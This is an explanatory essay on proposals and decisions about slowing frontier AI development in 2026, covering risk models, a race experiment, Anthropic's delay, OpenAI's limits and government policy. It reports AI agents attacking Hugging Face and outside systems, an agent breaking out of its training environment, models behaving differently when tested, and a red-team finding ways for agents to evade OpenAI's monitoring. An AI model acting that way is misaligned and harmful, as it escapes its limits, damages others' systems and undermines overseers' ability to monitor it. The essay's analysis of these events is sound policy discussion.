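In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two kinds of danger. Step hazard arises each time developers train a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how far they advance, not on how fast. State hazard comes from using a system of a given strength, so it builds up with every month of use.

Slowing down increases state hazard and does not by itself reduce step hazard. Suppose the *H* of 1.386 behind a 75% risk is half state hazard and half step hazard. If developers took twice as long at every stage and learned nothing about safety, state hazard would double and step hazard would stay the same. *H* would rise to 2.08 and the probability of catastrophe to 87.5%. To bring the risk back down to 75%, the extra time would have to produce enough safety knowledge to remove a third of the hazard at every stage.

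What people do during a pause can therefore matter more than the pause itself. In the two-country model, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 29% risk if the freed computing power goes to safety research. If it all goes to customers, the risk is 71% and the follower overtakes the leader. Even the 71% figure assumes that companies keep learning about safety at half the usual rate, for example by studying systems already in use. If companies in the model learned nothing about safety as time passed, they would have no reason to slow down, even under a common rule.

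Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan finds that no rule would let a government guarantee both a strict cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year unless that research were at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes elsewhere.

At 69%, one fairly simple plan would work. A company would spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develop AI at the original pace. Its computing power would have quadrupled during that year, so it could keep up that pace with only an eighth of it and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe would be about 8%. Customers would lose about 13% of the value they would otherwise have got from AI over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

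This is a good argument for measuring what safety research achieves before relying on a pause, but a weaker one against pausing, since it may be impossible to evaluate the research properly until people have more time to do it. The models also leave out misuse. During a pause, a terrorist could keep using existing systems, while governments might improve their defences against engineered viruses.

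### People in a laboratory race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people they had recruited online. Each played a company racing against one other person. In every round, each player chose either "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

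Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants did not. People who had taken more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often either. Participants seem to have been a little more careful in the 60% and 90% versions than when the maximum was 10%, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of that difference.

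The design may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, a player who chose Unsafe once would win the whole prize if their rival never chose it. That player's chance of a setback would be about 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version, a small difference for such a large reward.

The clearest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. People who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often in some situations, but the result was only just statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Fernández Domingos and Han found both patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so both should be tested again with new participants.

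The copying fits the idea that one careless developer can make others careless, but the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because everyone had a rival. It also left out the most important feature of a catastrophe, which is that it harms people who didn't take the risk. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken it. A better test would have some people develop the technology alone, and would let one player's disaster wipe out both players' earnings.

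## How companies and governments have handled these choices

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises that it would pause even if its rivals carried on. The Next Web reports that the organisers of November's statement against the company cite this decision. Keeping the promises might one day have lost Anthropic customers and influence over how others build AI, but without them outsiders could no longer count on the company to stop.

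A company's promise to stop even if others don't has some value, because one company's restraint lowers the risk somewhat in Gan's model. Anthropic's decision still allowed a pause but left it to the judgment of the company's leaders at the time. In November, they chose to pause briefly.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In January, Dario Amodei called substantially slowing AI untenable, but in September he argued for slowing it. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

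He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety work.
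- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can check that the other complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The other two depend on other people.

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. He writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster.

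By then, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on making models more capable to alignment and related projects. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it has paused model launches too. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making later models more capable.

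Amodei weighs the danger of going too fast against the drawbacks of going slowly, which he says include delayed cures and a greater chance that authoritarian states build powerful AI first. For these reasons he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### How much time this buys

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures would achieve. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Amodei wants the law to require the longer waits in the table.

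| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
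| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The six-week delay has a net effect of only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues. The waits have a larger effect because they apply to every new model, but it is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the project thinks its figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates also come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

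If they are roughly right, Anthropic's measures fall far short of Amodei's own standard of an extra year or two, since even a 60-day wait would add about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read the September essay as an offer to slow down to 50, but now thinks 85 is closer to what was offered, and he believes the driver needs to stop.

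In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half its lead. His critics compare the pause with the time needed to make AI safer. Lifland thinks people need many years to make the risk very small, and six weeks is a small part of that. A company can therefore give up much of its lead without delaying dangerous AI by much.

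The 2–3 day figure doesn't include the benefit of any safety work Anthropic does during the six-week delay. Preventing the theft of its next model, or finding a flaw in how it trains models, would lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Nobody outside the company can tell yet whether it has done either. The transfer of more than 100 staff may matter more than the delay, especially if they stay in their new roles after January.

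### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI suspended work on its strongest models in September, including training and tests, after an AI agent broke out of its training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost." The company seems to have been less careful earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The executives apparently could have heeded the warnings, though doing so might not have prevented the attacks.

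On November 30, the day Amodei's sequel appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

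OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also describes two pressures against strict limits on AI. Competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. A limit strict enough to keep people in control might sacrifice some of that competition and some of that capability.

OpenAI suggests basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess at a coin toss, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the suggestion a week earlier.

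The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's scores, which are logarithms of perplexity on the company's own unpublished code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 while models went from writing passable essays to doing original mathematics. A small error in setting a limit could therefore allow a large increase in capability.

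Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with his company's scores. He objected that scores from different companies are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. He also objected that companies facing a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for outputs that score well. He warned that this "may be a more dangerous path." For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity score, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability because they differ mainly in their training after pretraining.

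An independent body could address the first objection by testing every company's models on the same secret text. The second objection is more serious, because a rule based only on perplexity would have treated o1 as no advance on GPT-4o. Adding a test of what finished models can do would help, although Anthropic's safety tests have shown that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

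Even with a perfect measure, people would still have to decide where to put the limit. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which experiments can partly settle. It also says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. Kaplan's post does discuss outside evaluators. So far, the proposal is known only to have led two rivals to publish figures they used to keep private, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

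### Does a slowdown serve the leading companies?

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from September, suggests several ways the leading AI companies could benefit from the slowdown they propose. A voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leading companies could also use the time to earn back what they have spent, and "safety" would be a convenient explanation if their models stopped improving.

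In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that he will revise them if they stop benefiting it. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. OpenAI did delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

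The suspicion about models that have stopped improving is the weakest of these, since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, about two months after Amodei's first essay. The one about stricter laws is harder to dismiss, but Amodei's November proposals don't fit it well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum standard, that states should mostly be free to go further, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would ask for the opposite on all three. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model from being released, or even trained.

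Supporting strict rules in an essay is easy, and Anthropic's support would be more convincing if its lobbyists pressed for the same rules once a bill was before Congress. The suspicion about smaller competitors also has some basis. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips, and a company worth more than a trillion dollars will find it easier to afford the expensive safety work that rules might require.

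A rule can help the companies that propose it and still make everyone safer. Large airlines can afford safety inspections more easily than small ones, but the inspections make passengers on both safer. Whether the rules would hold when they hurt Anthropic matters more than whether Anthropic would gain from them.

Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors only because the government makes them. Evaluators at an AI company would sit beside people who earn several times as much, and many would hope to get jobs like theirs. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in fraud.

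Evaluators without legal powers have still had some effect. In the autumn, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning at all when they began. OpenAI says it now monitors all reinforcement learning for its most capable models. Voluntary access can therefore expose a problem that a company is willing to fix, but it is much less clear that it would stop a company from doing something profitable. Amodei seems to accept this, since he called for a law making access compulsory in his November essay.

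### What the US government did

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the US government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order said this was not a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

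Security and accountable government conflict here. Officials who can inspect a model before release may catch something dangerous, but companies and voters can't judge whether officials are using that power well without knowing the rules. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments owe people reasons they can examine, and this applies to restrictions of this kind as much as to a ban.

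The 19 days in June also show that the government can take a leading model off the market under existing law. That is a much smaller step than stopping companies from training new models, but it weakens the argument that nobody can restrain these companies. The government has chosen not to use its power to slow AI down.

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, citing fear of losing ground to China. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters." Taken literally, this means that losing the race would be at least as bad as losing control of AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that hold this view take the greatest risks. Someone can hold it without being mistaken about AI, if they think life under Chinese domination would be as bad as a catastrophe. Most Americans might not agree, but polls on the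 pace of AI did not include this question.

The administration obtained promises from AI companies instead of imposing limits on them. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding." Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord refers vaguely to future laws. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, but Amodei called it only "a start."

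Trump's language has since softened slightly. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave America far behind China. But two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation."

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The administration has put heavy pressure on an AI company for other reasons. Anthropic asked the US defence department for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

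According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models endangered national security. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

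Of the disputes of 2026, this one is the most clearly about values. Both sides could agree on what Claude can do and still disagree about who should decide how the armed forces use it. Elected governments normally decide how their armies fight, and few people would want a private company to be able to disable a weapon during a war. But an AI that obeys every order could serve a tyrant, and the company that builds it may be the last group able to object. Letting Anthropic decide would give a few unelected people a great deal of power, but the Pentagon already has a great deal and would gain more if it could decide without limits.

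A law passed by Congress on what military AI may do would be a better answer than either, because it would bind the armed forces without giving a company a veto. The court cases won't settle what military AI may do, because they concern whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic. Meanwhile, any other developer thinking of asking for similar limits knows that it might be penalized by the government as well as lose ground to rival companies.

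### China, and talks between states

Bessent's statement that "the Chinese won't pause" is an American official's prediction, not a report that China refused an offer to pause. The US government could test the prediction by making such an offer, but it can't credibly propose a slowdown to China after rejecting one for itself.

On October 16, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. But the draft exempts technology that is already public and would not limit how fast Chinese companies improve their models, so we can infer little from it about whether China would agree to a slowdown.

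The United States and China have begun to cooperate in a small way. Amodei welcomes steps the White House has taken to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a war, for example if an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid and Beijing thought Washington had ordered it. But it wouldn't limit what either side builds. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

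People who want a slowdown disagree about what should come next. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while still denying it advanced chips, to preserve the American lead. Lifland argues that this lead is far too short. In his view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach an agreement. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

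Amodei's plan requires China to trust a rival that is trying to hold it back. Lifland's plan gives up part of the lead before China has promised anything. The AI Futures Project's earlier *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules, which would at least give American negotiators a working system to point to. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about rules within a country than between countries, though fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that governments have made efforts on the necessary scale before. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties.

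### What happened at Asilomar

Scientists have held back a dangerous technology before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists, headed by Paul Berg, asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

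This is encouraging partly because the scientists acted before anyone had been hurt and without knowing how great the danger was. They also stopped for a limited time and a definite purpose, as Amodei now recommends. Later evidence suggested that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared, and the authorities relaxed the rules. The pause did little harm, and genetic engineering went on to produce insulin and vaccines.

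But EconoTimes points out that AI companies are rushing to make money from a new technology, and argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft under pressure to catch up with Airbus. In 1975, when the biotechnology industry barely existed, a biologist who waited a year risked losing credit for a discovery, whereas an AI company that waited a year might lose a market worth trillions of dollars.

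The biologists also depended on public money, so one agency could turn their agreement into rules and withhold grants from anyone who broke them. The leading AI companies raise money from investors, who expect a return. A government could enforce rules in a similar way by controlling chips and data centres, but the American government has declined to do so.

Asilomar had little effect on governments that wanted to use biology as a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to include genetic engineering. An agreement among American AI companies would have the same weakness unless China joined and there was some way to check compliance.

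AI companies still had choices in 2026 despite competition. OpenAI postponed its share sale and Anthropic went ahead, though they faced much the same investors and rivals. Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei says that when people turn down other companies because Anthropic does something responsible, those companies soon become interested in doing it too. This is his account of his own strategy, and Mowshowitz objects that a company that races to be the safest leader also encourages others to race for the lead. OpenAI did agree to admit outside evaluators after Anthropic had, although the publicity about OpenAI's escaped agents may have mattered more.

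Competition seems to have limited how much any company was prepared to do alone. Anthropic gave up six weeks, which it could do without losing its place. Measures that might gain years, such as agreed limits on capability, a legal limit on speed or a treaty with China, are all still proposals that others must accept first. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* made the same point about companies and countries. When scientists at Asilomar asked for restraint, a government agency made it a rule, but when many people in the industry asked for it in 2026, the government that could have done the same told them to police themselves.
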